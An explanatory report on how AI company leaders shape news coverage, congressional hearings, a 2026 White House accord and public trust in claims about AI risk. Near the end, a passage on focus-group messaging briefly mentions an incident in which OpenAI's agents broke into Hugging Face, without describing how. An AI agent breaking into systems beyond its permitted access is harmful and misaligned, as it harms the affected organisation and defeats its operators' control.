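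Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that cited only people without a stake or cited nobody. Some of this difference probably comes from the choice of story, since a reporter writing a friendly feature about a product has less reason to call a critic. About a fifth of the articles that cited only people with a stake were still mainly negative, because the journalists added their own criticism. Across the whole sample, complaints that AI had fallen short of its promises were more common than grand predictions. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a similar result for three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, whose reporting between 2020 and 2023 was more critical than scholars had assumed.

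ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought far more news coverage of AI and more talk of danger. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, from the six months on either side of the release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as somebody issuing a warning or holding a position of power. Quoted statements and references to leaders both became more common. The share of articles with danger-related language rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became about three times as frequent relative to everything else.

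In this study, "leaders" includes politicians, and ChatGPT wrote some of the extra statements. Much of the new worry also concerned fraud and cheating. The increase therefore does not by itself show that executives were taking over the subject of risk.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted whose judgments appeared in stories specifically about catastrophic AI risk. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by listing everyone whose estimate of the danger appeared in the stories that followed Amodei's September essay, and noting how often the reporter had asked someone with no stake in an AI company to assess it. For now, the claim that executives dominate coverage of AI risk rests mainly on counts of other coverage.

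### How public figures made AI risk a topic

There is some evidence that famous people put existential risk on the public agenda. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, analysed Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 using the theory of the social amplification of risk. It holds that how much the public worries depends partly on the hazard and partly on the people and organisations that pass on news of it, who can make it seem larger or smaller. Worry about chemical plants typically begins with an accident, but there had been no such accident with AI. Neri and Cozman found that the image of AI as risky was mostly about existential risk, which became popular after the last quarter of 2014, and that the source was public statements by "experts".

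In October 2014 Musk said that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". Bill Gates later said that he was also concerned and agreed with Musk, according to a timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). Neither man was an AI researcher, so they were experts only in a loose sense.

However, dates alone can't show how much of the change was due to Musk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out that summer, and Musk recommended it in his post comparing AI with nuclear weapons. His post carried Bostrom's argument to millions of people who would otherwise never have encountered it. Such attention helps researchers, but the executive chooses which of them the public hears about. Twitter's users were also a small and unusual part of the public, and a change among them doesn't show whether the wider public believed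 what it heard.

### Why a chief executive's remark becomes news

Huang's "0% chance" remark to CBS News was news in itself, so a reporter could write about it without new evidence and publish within the hour. A computer scientist who holds the same opinion usually needs a new paper before anyone reports it, and an editor may still ask why readers should care what this particular scientist thinks.

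Readers with savings have a further reason to care about Huang. Nvidia was the first company to reach a market value of $5 trillion, and at that value a remark that moved its share price by 1% would add or remove about $50 billion. An investor may need to know what Huang said even if it was foolish, which is a good reason to report a remark but not evidence that it is true.

Executives' statements are also easy for journalists to obtain. Everything-PR's *6 PR People for Every Journalist* (2026) used US government statistics to count 6.4 public relations specialists for every working journalist, up from 3.2 in 2004. Most of those specialists don't work on AI, and Everything-PR serves the public relations trade, but the upward trend is clear enough. One British technology journalist told Brennen and colleagues that an email mentioning AI arrived probably every day. Some of the journalists they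 interviewed strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Universities have press offices too, but many can't match a large company's spending.

Reporters on deadline go back to people who have given them usable quotations before, because finding a new source takes time and the new person may be dull. Some reporters also admitted taking quotations from other outlets' articles, so one appearance tends to produce several more. These habits would favour anyone who is well known and talks well, which helps to explain why Bengio appeared so often in Canada. People who are lucky early also get more chances later, as in the markets where a giant company's success is the weakest evidence of its founder's skill.

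Familiar faces also make a complicated subject easier to present, and a magazine cover can't show the thousands of researchers whose papers made AI possible. Time magazine chose "the architects of AI" as its Person of the Year for 2025, and one of its covers showed eight people sitting on a steel beam. Fortune's *Time names the architects of AI* (2025) lists seven who headed companies or, in Demis Hassabis's case, Google's AI division, along with Fei-Fei Li, an AI pioneer who had recently launched her own start-up.

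Karl Bode, a former telecommunications reporter, is probably the sharpest critic of the resulting journalism. In *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, he objects to stories that repeat an executive's claim with no context, correction or challenge. The headlines he cites include one from TechRadar about Altman predicting that artificial superintelligence would arrive that year. His four mock rules for the genre are that the reporter must never challenge the claim, mention the executive's earlier false or failed promises, ask an independent expert, or return later to tell readers whether the claim came true.

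Bode's last rule matters most for judging AI forecasts, because a forecast with a date is one of the few executive claims that any reader could eventually check. Without a follow-up story, the executive gets attention for making the forecast and loses nothing if it fails. A layperson who wanted to use track records, as Alvin Goldman recommends, would have to compile them from old articles.

Bode writes as a polemicist and doesn't claim to have measured anything. He chose headlines that fit his argument, and an article can examine a claim that its headline only repeats. ABC News broke his third rule in its reporting on Amodei's September warning by asking two academics what they thought of the threats. The studies of newspapers also found more criticism than his account would lead readers to expect. His complaint is probably most accurate for the short items that business sites produce in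 large numbers, while the academic studies have mostly looked at more prestigious newspapers.

### "Experts" and "outside experts"

Journalists also signal how much authority a source has through the labels they use. Barakat noticed that The New York Times tended to call people inside the industry "AI experts" when they discussed what a technology could do, but called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". Academics and people from civil society appeared less often, and usually as sceptics or contrarians, whatever the substance of their claims. One article named the industry's experts but attributed the opposing view to unnamed "civil society groups and academics".

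The distinction between insiders and outsiders is reasonable for claims about unreleased models, which people inside a company see first. It makes much less sense for claims about legislation or the odds of a catastrophe. For example, a political scientist who has spent twenty years on arms control is an expert on treaties despite being an outsider at OpenAI.

Barakat read one newspaper closely and gives only a few examples, so it is hard to tell how common the practice is. Reporters also often use "outside" to show that a source doesn't work for the company in the story, which may make a careful reader trust the source more. A fairly inexpensive experiment could show how these labels affect trust by attributing the same quotation about AI risk to an "AI expert", an "outside expert" or a "critic" and asking people how far they believed it.

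### Essays and podcasts

Leaders who dislike how journalists treat them can now publish for themselves. Altman and Amodei put long essays on their personal websites. Marc Andreessen's investment firm publishes his essays and runs podcasts, and David Sacks co-hosts the podcast *All-In* with other investors. CARMA noted in 2026 that podcasts were becoming more important to executives, who use them to give more nuanced views than a news story has room for. Listeners benefit because an hour of conversation can show how someone reasons, which a ten-word quotation can't. But the host decides whether to challenge a weak point, and a host who invests in the same companies has little reason to.

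An essay also lets its author control the wording and timing, and newspapers then report it as news, as they did around the world with Amodei's essay of September 2026. Officials who read such essays may later invite their authors to meetings. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) examined how Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, both from the autumn of 2024, establish their authors' authority. Although Altman's essay runs to about a thousand words and Amodei's to about ten thousand, Barkett argues that both make the same four rhetorical moves.

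The first move is to reject the role of prophet while still making sweeping predictions. Amodei writes that he is often put off by AI leaders who sound like prophets leading their people to salvation, then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. The second move presents the technology as the next step in history, which makes the decisions of particular companies look inevitable. Altman, for example, places an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages. Both authors also concede risks, but in Barkett's view they do so without changing their optimistic forecast. Altman grants in half a sentence that the story won't be entirely positive, then says that the upside is tremendous. The last move makes the author's company seem indispensable without advertising it. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" sometimes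 means humanity and sometimes the people building AI.

Barkett's account is most convincing on the last point. A reader of either essay learns a good deal about what AI might do for the poor and the sick, but almost nothing about who would profit. Barkett is less fair to Amodei on risk and uncertainty. *Machines of Loving Grace* names five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of physical experiments. Barkett grants that this is a real attempt to bound the forecast, but then treats it mainly as a way of sounding scientific. A reader could equally say that Amodei, by explaining these limits, has given critics something to attack.

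Barkett's study also has no comparison group. He chose two essays of the same kind by two people in the same position, and found them alike. To show that the four moves are particular to AI company leaders, he would need to look for them in essays by academics and campaigners, who also sometimes disclaim grand predictions before making them. Barkett acknowledges that his method can't show whether readers were persuaded. His analysis may also fit Amodei's later writing less well, since the September essay asks for outside evaluators inside Amodei's own company, which would be an odd request if he were trying to look indispensable.

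### Musk's posts on X

Musk is unusual in owning the platform he posts on, X, which he bought in 2022, when it was called Twitter. Two Australian communication researchers, Graham and Andrejevic, studied what happened to his posts around 13 July 2024, when someone tried to assassinate Donald Trump and Musk endorsed him. They compared Musk's account with those of other prominent users, and Republican-leaning accounts with Democratic-leaning ones. The Independent reported that the study covered more than 56,000 posts. According to Graham's later summary, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, reposts by 238% and likes by 186% after 13 July, far more than for the other accounts.

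Graham and Andrejevic wrote that the pattern "may indicate an algorithmic shift" in Musk's favour, meaning a change in the software that decides which posts people see. They were right to be cautious, because Musk had just made himself a central figure in an election on one of its most dramatic days, and people would have looked for his posts even if the software had not changed. Comparing his account with the others can't rule this out, because none of their owners was in his position.

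Part of the rise seems to have come from readers' interest. Reposts grew faster than views, so reposts per view went up by about 42% (3.38 divided by 2.38), and likes per view went up by about 20%. If X had only shown Musk's posts to more people, many of the new viewers would have cared less about him, and these rates should have stayed level or fallen. X may still have contributed, because software that promotes whatever people are already sharing would turn a burst of interest into a much larger audience, even without a rule that mentioned Musk.

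Only X's own records could show whether somebody changed the software in July 2024. Musk owns that data, so outsiders can find out little about his reach, and Graham and Andrejevic complain that the platform has become harder for researchers to examine. Their technical report is about an American election and does not test posts about AI. Whether or not the software was changed, Musk had more than 200 million followers at the time, and newspapers regularly report his posts to people who have never used X.

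## How governments come to consult them

Officials follow the same news as everyone else, but they also have their own reasons to consult technology executives. AI companies hold information that the state lacks, such as test results for unreleased models. Dickinson (2026) notes in *Law Proofing the Future* that existing agencies turn to experts in the regulated industry partly because they lack the expertise and resources to regulate new technologies comprehensively. Governments also need the companies' cooperation, because a testing scheme achieves little if companies don't hand over their models. A famous witness also draws press coverage to a hearing that might otherwise get little attention.

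The right guest depends on which of these reasons is behind the invitation. A senator who wants to know how a model behaved would often learn more from the engineer who tested it than from the chief executive. A president who wants a promise needs someone who can commit the company, which the engineer can't. If the aim is publicity, the guest only has to be famous. Panels of chief executives are therefore good for getting commitments and headlines, but they are rarely the best way to find out facts.

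### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Sam Altman first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He proposed a new federal agency to license the most capable AI models. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, asked the three witnesses what rules they would make, and then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer them. Altman replied that he loved his current job. When Kennedy asked whether anyone else would be qualified, Altman offered to send recommendations.

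Kennedy may have been half joking, but he was asking about work well outside Altman's experience. Running a regulator means writing rules that hold up in court and inspecting reluctant companies, and Altman had done neither. Kennedy was also asking the head of a company to help choose its supervisor. The senators also had no single industry view to adopt, since Christina Montgomery of IBM, who sat on the same panel, wanted rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself.

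In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied this hearing and five later ones by the same subcommittee, which together produced 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then coded the testimony in passages of one to six lines, looking for recurring ideas about AI.

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and at one point counts ten of sixteen as coming from industry. But the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses, and a recount shows a more mixed group.

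| Category in Leach's appendix | Number | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | Altman, Dario Amodei, Montgomery, William Dally of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft, and the heads of three small companies that make or detect synthetic media |
| Technology industry and another field | 3 | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 | Helen Toner, William Saunders |
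| Academia, with no industry label | 4 | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog, Jeff Jarvis, David Evan Harris |
| Media companies and their associations | 3 | Danielle Coffey, Curtis LeGeyt, Roger Lynch |
| State government | 1 | David Scanlan |

Of the 21 witnesses, 38% belonged only to the technology industry. The share rises to 52% if witnesses with a partial connection are included, and to 62% if former insiders are added. However, these wider counts include some of the industry's best-known critics, such as Saunders, who had left OpenAI and came to criticise it, and Bengio, who had called for a pause in AI development. Only two witnesses ran companies that train the most capable models, and none were investors.

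The subcommittee also arranged some of its panels sensibly. In July 2023 Amodei testified alongside Bengio and Russell, two leading AI researchers who could dispute anything he got wrong. At its last hearing, in September 2024, the subcommittee heard from people who knew AI companies from the inside but no longer worked for the leading labs. Toner, for example, had served on OpenAI's board, and Mitchell had done research at Google. Such witnesses can supply some of the information governments need without having a company to defend, although their knowledge gradually goes out of date after they leave.

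Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. According to Leach, senators often dropped the uncertainty in the original claims. For example, Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second hearing, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". A legislator who counts a hoped-for benefit as an existing one will probably accept more risk in exchange for it.

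Some of Leach's other examples are weaker. Senator Dick Durbin, whom Leach also quotes, did keep the word "potential". Leach pairs Dally's remark that the AI genie was out of the bottle with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, about four months later. Senator Chris Coons also raised the threat of Chinese values at the first hearing, long before an executive warned against China's approach to regulation at the fifth. Senators and executives may have picked up these ideas from the same newspapers. The most extravagant figure came from Russell, an academic, who valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

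Leach's study shows that senators sometimes stated the industry's hopes too confidently. It doesn't count how often they repeated or challenged a claim, so it doesn't show how common this was, or whether they would have talked differently if no executives had come.

### The Insight Forum and the hearing of May 2025

On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, held the first of nine AI Insight Forums. More than 60 senators came to hear just over twenty guests, among them Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai. Schumer had also invited union leaders, civil-rights advocates and two researchers known for auditing AI systems, Deborah Raji and Rumman Chowdhury. They took part in the discussion, but most of the photographs in the next day's papers showed billionaires.

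Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and said afterwards that all of them had raised their hands. The question was so broad that supporters of a licensing agency and supporters of a few voluntary standards could both say yes. The forum was closed to the press and the public. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, objected to letting the largest technology companies advise Congress in private. A closed meeting may encourage frankness, but it prevents outside specialists from correcting what an executive tells the senators.

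The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing in May 2025 was open but had a narrower panel. All four witnesses were executives. They were Altman, Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The hearing was about competition with China, chips and electricity, which such executives know well, but the senators also asked about regulation. Altman, who had proposed licences two years earlier, now agreed that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. The panel included no academic researcher, such as Bengio or Russell, who could have asked him why he had changed his mind.

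### The White House meeting of 29 September 2026

President Trump invited AI executives to lunch about two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) names 19 people from business and ten officials who accepted, not counting Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Three of the 19 were investors: David Sacks, Brad Gerstner and Chamath Palihapitiya. Nobody on the list came from a university, a union or a civil-society organisation. Altman had a company conference that day, so OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went instead.

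The guests disagreed about the danger. Kinnard (2026) reported in *'We can't stifle it'* that Huang and Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI, while Amodei and Musk wanted safety measures to catch up. But all four, along with Brockman and Pichai, signed a voluntary accord with Trump. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. Companies were already doing some of this or had already promised it.

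Zuckerberg said the AI leaders who agreed to the accord had drafted the list of principles themselves, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other. He also planned to consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement.

It is difficult to tell whose advice prevailed. The accord's external auditors partly meet Amodei's request for outside evaluators inside each company. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own controls may never assess whether those controls are adequate, and the accord gives no agency enforcement power. On the same day, Trump promised never to stifle AI's growth, which was closer to Huang's position. But Trump had dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity before the lunch, so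 Huang may not have persuaded him.

Academics gave their views only after the president had signed the accord, when reporters asked for them. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that anyone should rely so heavily on self-policing.

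### Investors who take office

In December 2024, Trump chose Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a post usually called AI "czar". Sacks held it as a part-time government employee and remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He and two other officials signed the administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025.

Sacks's current position is less clear. In September 2026, Isenstadt and Curi described him as the former AI czar, while CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* called him a top Trump adviser on AI. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar. Clayton was also to lead a new White House "Super Intelligence Force" (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Sacks therefore seems to be advising the president without holding the office.

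An investor who holds a government post has much more influence than one who testifies. A witness's claims go on the record, where others can answer them, but an official can draft orders and decide who else gets a meeting. Sacks has a law degree and knows the technology business well. Critics of his appointment have objected mainly to his investments. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in 708 technology companies, at least 449 of them with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence, accuses him of steering policy to the industry's benefit.

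Investors in office don't always play down the danger. In 2023 Britain appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its new taskforce on advanced AI. Two months earlier he had published an essay warning against a race to build "God-like AI". He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build advanced AI models or make safety tools for them. That removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but he still wasn't a neutral judge of AI risk because he had already taken a public position on it.

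### Political spending

Money can buy access for people who have no reputation for knowledge. Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump to win the 2024 election and then led the administration's cost-cutting programme. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started with over $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. People on both sides of the debate over AI risk now pay to be heard, though at those dates the side offering reassurance had far more to spend.

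A field experiment by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, published in 2016, tested whether donating gets people meetings. A campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It told a randomly chosen share of the offices that the members were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told about the donations. The members asked for the same meeting on the same subject each time, so their knowledge can't explain the difference.

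The experiment involved ordinary donors and measured meetings, not votes. An executive who also controls a large employer and a fund worth $100 million presumably has a bigger advantage. An invitation to the White House is therefore poor evidence that anyone there has judged the guest's competence. Journalists who treat such invitations as a credential may be crediting a guest with knowledge when the invitation came from donating.

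### What companies tell regulators

AI companies also influence governments in less visible ways than hearings and lunches. For a 2024 study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry shapes American rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials choose to work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over information. Seven said that officials defer to people in the industry because of their status, which is an example of prestige bias. These counts reflect the experts' opinions and don't measure how much each channel changes decisions.

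Before making a rule, a federal agency usually has to invite and consider written comments from the public. A later study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), looked at what companies submit. It collected comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten agencies. After dropping very short comments and mass campaigns, it had 2,664 comments left, and it used a language model to extract every source they cited.

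In this collection, comments from universities and civil-society organisations contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length, although earlier researchers had warned that companies could gain an advantage over regulators by submitting large amounts of technical material. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and businesses relied mostly on websites. The researchers who analysed the comments found no reliable difference in how often businesses and other commenters cited their own work, although they had expected businesses to do so more often. Just 38 commenters, from several kinds of organisation, made over half of all self-citations.

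Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how the industry uses information to capture regulators. That seems right for citations, but most of the information that makes a lab head worth consulting is unpublished, so a citation count would miss it. A company can describe an internal test in one paragraph without citing anything, and the agency may have no other source for it. The business category also includes every kind of company that commented, so its averages are weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI in particular.

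People have drawn opposite conclusions about regulation from the same evidence of industry power. Most of Wei's experts feared that company influence would produce weak rules or none. Dickinson, a law professor, argues that large technology companies are likely to shape any rules that target them, and so prefers to rely on general law about fraud, contracts and injury. His argument is strongest for familiar harms such as defamation, where victims can sue and courts can adapt old principles. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because there may be nobody left to sue and damages can't restore what people have lost.

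### Experts inside government

A government that employs its own researchers has less need to rely on executives' claims about what a model can do. Hogarth's taskforce became Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which has recruited researchers from leading labs. It tests models before and after release, so officials can compare a company's claims with their own results. They still need companies to give them early access to the models, even when they don't need the companies' expertise.

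A similar body in the US Commerce Department is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Technical staff can free a government from relying on executives for facts, but if political appointees decide which results matter, an executive with access to those appointees may still have the final say.

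### Whether their presence has changed the law

Research on federal rules in general is mixed on whether well-resourced commenters have more influence. Tran and colleagues describe early studies that found little sign of disproportionate business influence, and later studies, with more data, that found well-resourced commenters influenced final rules more than others did. In a survey of 115 former environmental regulators, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But an analysis of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discussed comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, possibly to protect the rule from a lawsuit.

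The record on AI is mixed too. Four months after Altman proposed a licensing agency, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that included one. Altman's testimony may have helped, although Marcus had called for an agency at the same hearing. Congress never enacted the plan. In May 2025 Altman told the Commerce Committee that companies would struggle to comply with fifty different sets of state rules. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, supported a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Altman's access to the committee was not enough to save the proposal. Amodei's opposition may not have been decisive either, since many state officials had also objected.

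The White House then pursued a similar aim without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and giving Sacks's office a role in carrying this out. The order can't repeal state laws, but it can make them more expensive to enforce. It is better evidence of influence than any of the hearings, though Trump may well have wanted it anyway.

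The absence of a law is even harder to interpret. Companies that want no regulation get their way whenever Congress fails to agree, which often happens without their influence. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that several large companies opposed, but he gave his own reasons. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite, has warned that a match between a rule and a group's preferences doesn't by itself establish capture, and the same caution applies when there is no rule.

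The accord of September 2026 is the clearest case of executives shaping a government text, since Zuckerberg said that they drafted its principles. The accord says that turning its steps into laws and regulations may make sense over time, though it is not itself a law. If Congress ever does so, it could start from the companies' own draft.

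## Whether the public believes them

Sam Altman and Elon Musk get more news coverage than any other leaders in AI, yet about seven in ten young Americans say they don't trust either man to act responsibly on AI. That figure comes from a poll published in August 2026 by the television channel CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). They asked more than 1,000 US adults aged 18 to 34 "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and named nine technology leaders. For each of the nine, at least 65% answered "don't trust".

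According to TechSpot, Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. Altman had 31%, Musk 30%, Mark Zuckerberg 29%, Sundar Pichai of Google 26% and Dario Amodei 24%, with Jensen Huang somewhere between Zuckerberg and Pichai. Peter Thiel and Alex Karp, the chairman and chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, came last with 21% and 19%. A leader's position on AI risk seems to have made little difference, since Amodei, who warns about the risks, scored at most five points below Huang, who offers reassurance.

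Amodei's low score may partly reflect obscurity. The published shares for "trust" and "don't trust" add up to 100%, so people who had never heard of him apparently had no way to say so. When asked to judge a stranger who runs an AI company, people will probably choose "don't trust". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), written for the polling company Morning Consult, found that 73% of US adults had no opinion of Anthropic in March and April 2026, compared with 44% for OpenAI.

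Fame doesn't reliably help, though. In a June 2025 poll by Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, 50% of Americans disapproved of Altman and 74% disapproved of Zuckerberg. The net scores imply that 14% approved of Altman and 15% of Zuckerberg. Many more people had an opinion of Zuckerberg, and nearly all the additional opinions were unfavourable.

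### Adults of all ages

Older Americans do not trust technology leaders much either. In November 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 33% of US adults had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group in the survey (Ludwig 2026, *Key finding*).

From 27 to 30 May 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,501 US adults whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that independent scientists came first, with 54% trusting them "a lot" or "some", compared with 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34% trusted them "not at all". The 13% is not comparable with the 54%, because it leaves out people who answered "some". The network released the results on the day of a gala whose sponsors included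 Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, so it had no obvious reason to make executives look bad.

The same survey asked whose judgment on AI regulation people would trust more, an AI company's chief executive or their own member of Congress. The member of Congress led by 34% to 26%, with 40% unsure. Among the 18% of adults who use AI several times a day, the executive led by 44% to 34%. Using a chatbot often gives people no evidence of whether the person who runs the company understands legislation, so this may be a halo effect, in which a good product improves people's opinion of its maker's judgment. Another possible explanation is that people who already trusted AI companies became the heaviest users.

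In another Morning Consult survey reported by Laughlin, 1,048 US adults said on 6 May 2026 whether they agreed with a series of statements about American AI companies. Only 12% agreed that "their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy", but only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run these companies. At least 60% agreed with neither statement, so most Americans seem not to have a firm view.

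The CNBC poll covered only people under 35, so it may also exaggerate how much the whole country distrusts these leaders. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of all adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Gallup's question covered all businesses, not just AI companies, so it measures opinion of AI executives only indirectly.

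### Acting responsibly and telling the truth

Most of these polls ask about the leaders' conduct rather than their honesty. Someone may expect Altman to release a dangerous product and still believe what he says about its abilities. Someone else may think Huang means well but doesn't understand the risk. A poll on whether people believe these leaders about catastrophe would have to ask separately about honesty and knowledge, and hardly any do.

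Edelman's *Flash Poll* (2025) comes closest to measuring whether the public believes technology executives and investors about AI risk. Edelman, a public relations firm, surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025. It asked how much they trusted various kinds of people "to tell you the truth about generative AI", which produces text and images. The table shows the percentage who trusted each group.

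| Group | US | UK | Germany | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and relatives | 71 | 71 | 60 | 69 | 88 |
| Scientists and AI researchers | 53 | 60 | 55 | 72 | 87 |
| Own employer's chief executive (asked of employees only) | 50 | 52 | 46 | 67 | 83 |
| Chief executives in general | 27 | 32 | 33 | 54 | 83 |

Americans were about half as likely to trust chief executives as to trust scientists, but they were more likely to trust friends and family than either. Few people's relatives know much about generative AI, so respondents were probably judging sincerity more than expertise. Employees also trusted their own chief executive far more than the public trusted chief executives in general. The Chinese results show that distrust of executives is not universal. Edelman didn't ask about AI companies' executives in particular, or about catastrophic risk, and Americans who distrust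 "CEOs" may have been thinking of those in other industries, such as banking.

In Laughlin's survey, only 13% agreed that AI companies are upfront about their products' limitations and potential risks, while 33% agreed that they dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns. The survey had no statement about whether the companies exaggerate the danger, which Huang and David Sacks accuse them of doing, so it can't show how many people share that suspicion. People who think that companies hide risks have much more reason to discount an executive's reassurance than a warning.

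Americans trust scientists more than businesses in general to verify information, but the gap has narrowed. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a survey of 1,036 US adults in July and August, 49% said they were extremely or very likely to consider information factual if scientists had verified it, and 13% said the same about verification by a business. In 2020 the figures were 63% and 12%. AI researchers may benefit less from this trust than other scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes University of Pennsylvania surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which AI scientists ranked below climate scientists and scientists in general, mainly because people worried about the unintended consequences of their work.

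Working for a company seems to reduce trust even in people with scientific training. Fortune (2024) reported an earlier Edelman survey in which 74% trusted scientists and 66% trusted "company technical experts", many of whom are qualified scientists. That eight-point gap is much smaller than the 26-point American gap between scientists and chief executives. The surveys asked different questions, but the comparison suggests that working for a company explains only part of the lower trust in chief executives.

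### Whether their warnings persuade

Polls about trust can't show whether an executive's words change anyone's mind, because people can be influenced by someone they say they distrust. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, looked at this more directly in two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script.

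In the first round of dial tests, on 28 and 29 July 2026, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

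These focus groups are weak evidence that an event persuades people better than a famous name does, though it may well do so. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and focus groups are usually small. It did not assign participants to the two scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It was looking for a message that would build support for safety rules, which gave it a reason to see success in the new version. The failure of the first version among conservatives is more credible, since Engagious had written that script to persuade them.

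That failure is a little surprising, because Musk spent heavily to get Donald Trump elected. The script used all three names together, so conservatives may have distrusted Altman and Amodei, or Musk as well, or they may have found the danger far-fetched whoever described it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) offers some support for the last explanation. It tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest.

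 Conservatives might have been just as unmoved by a professor.

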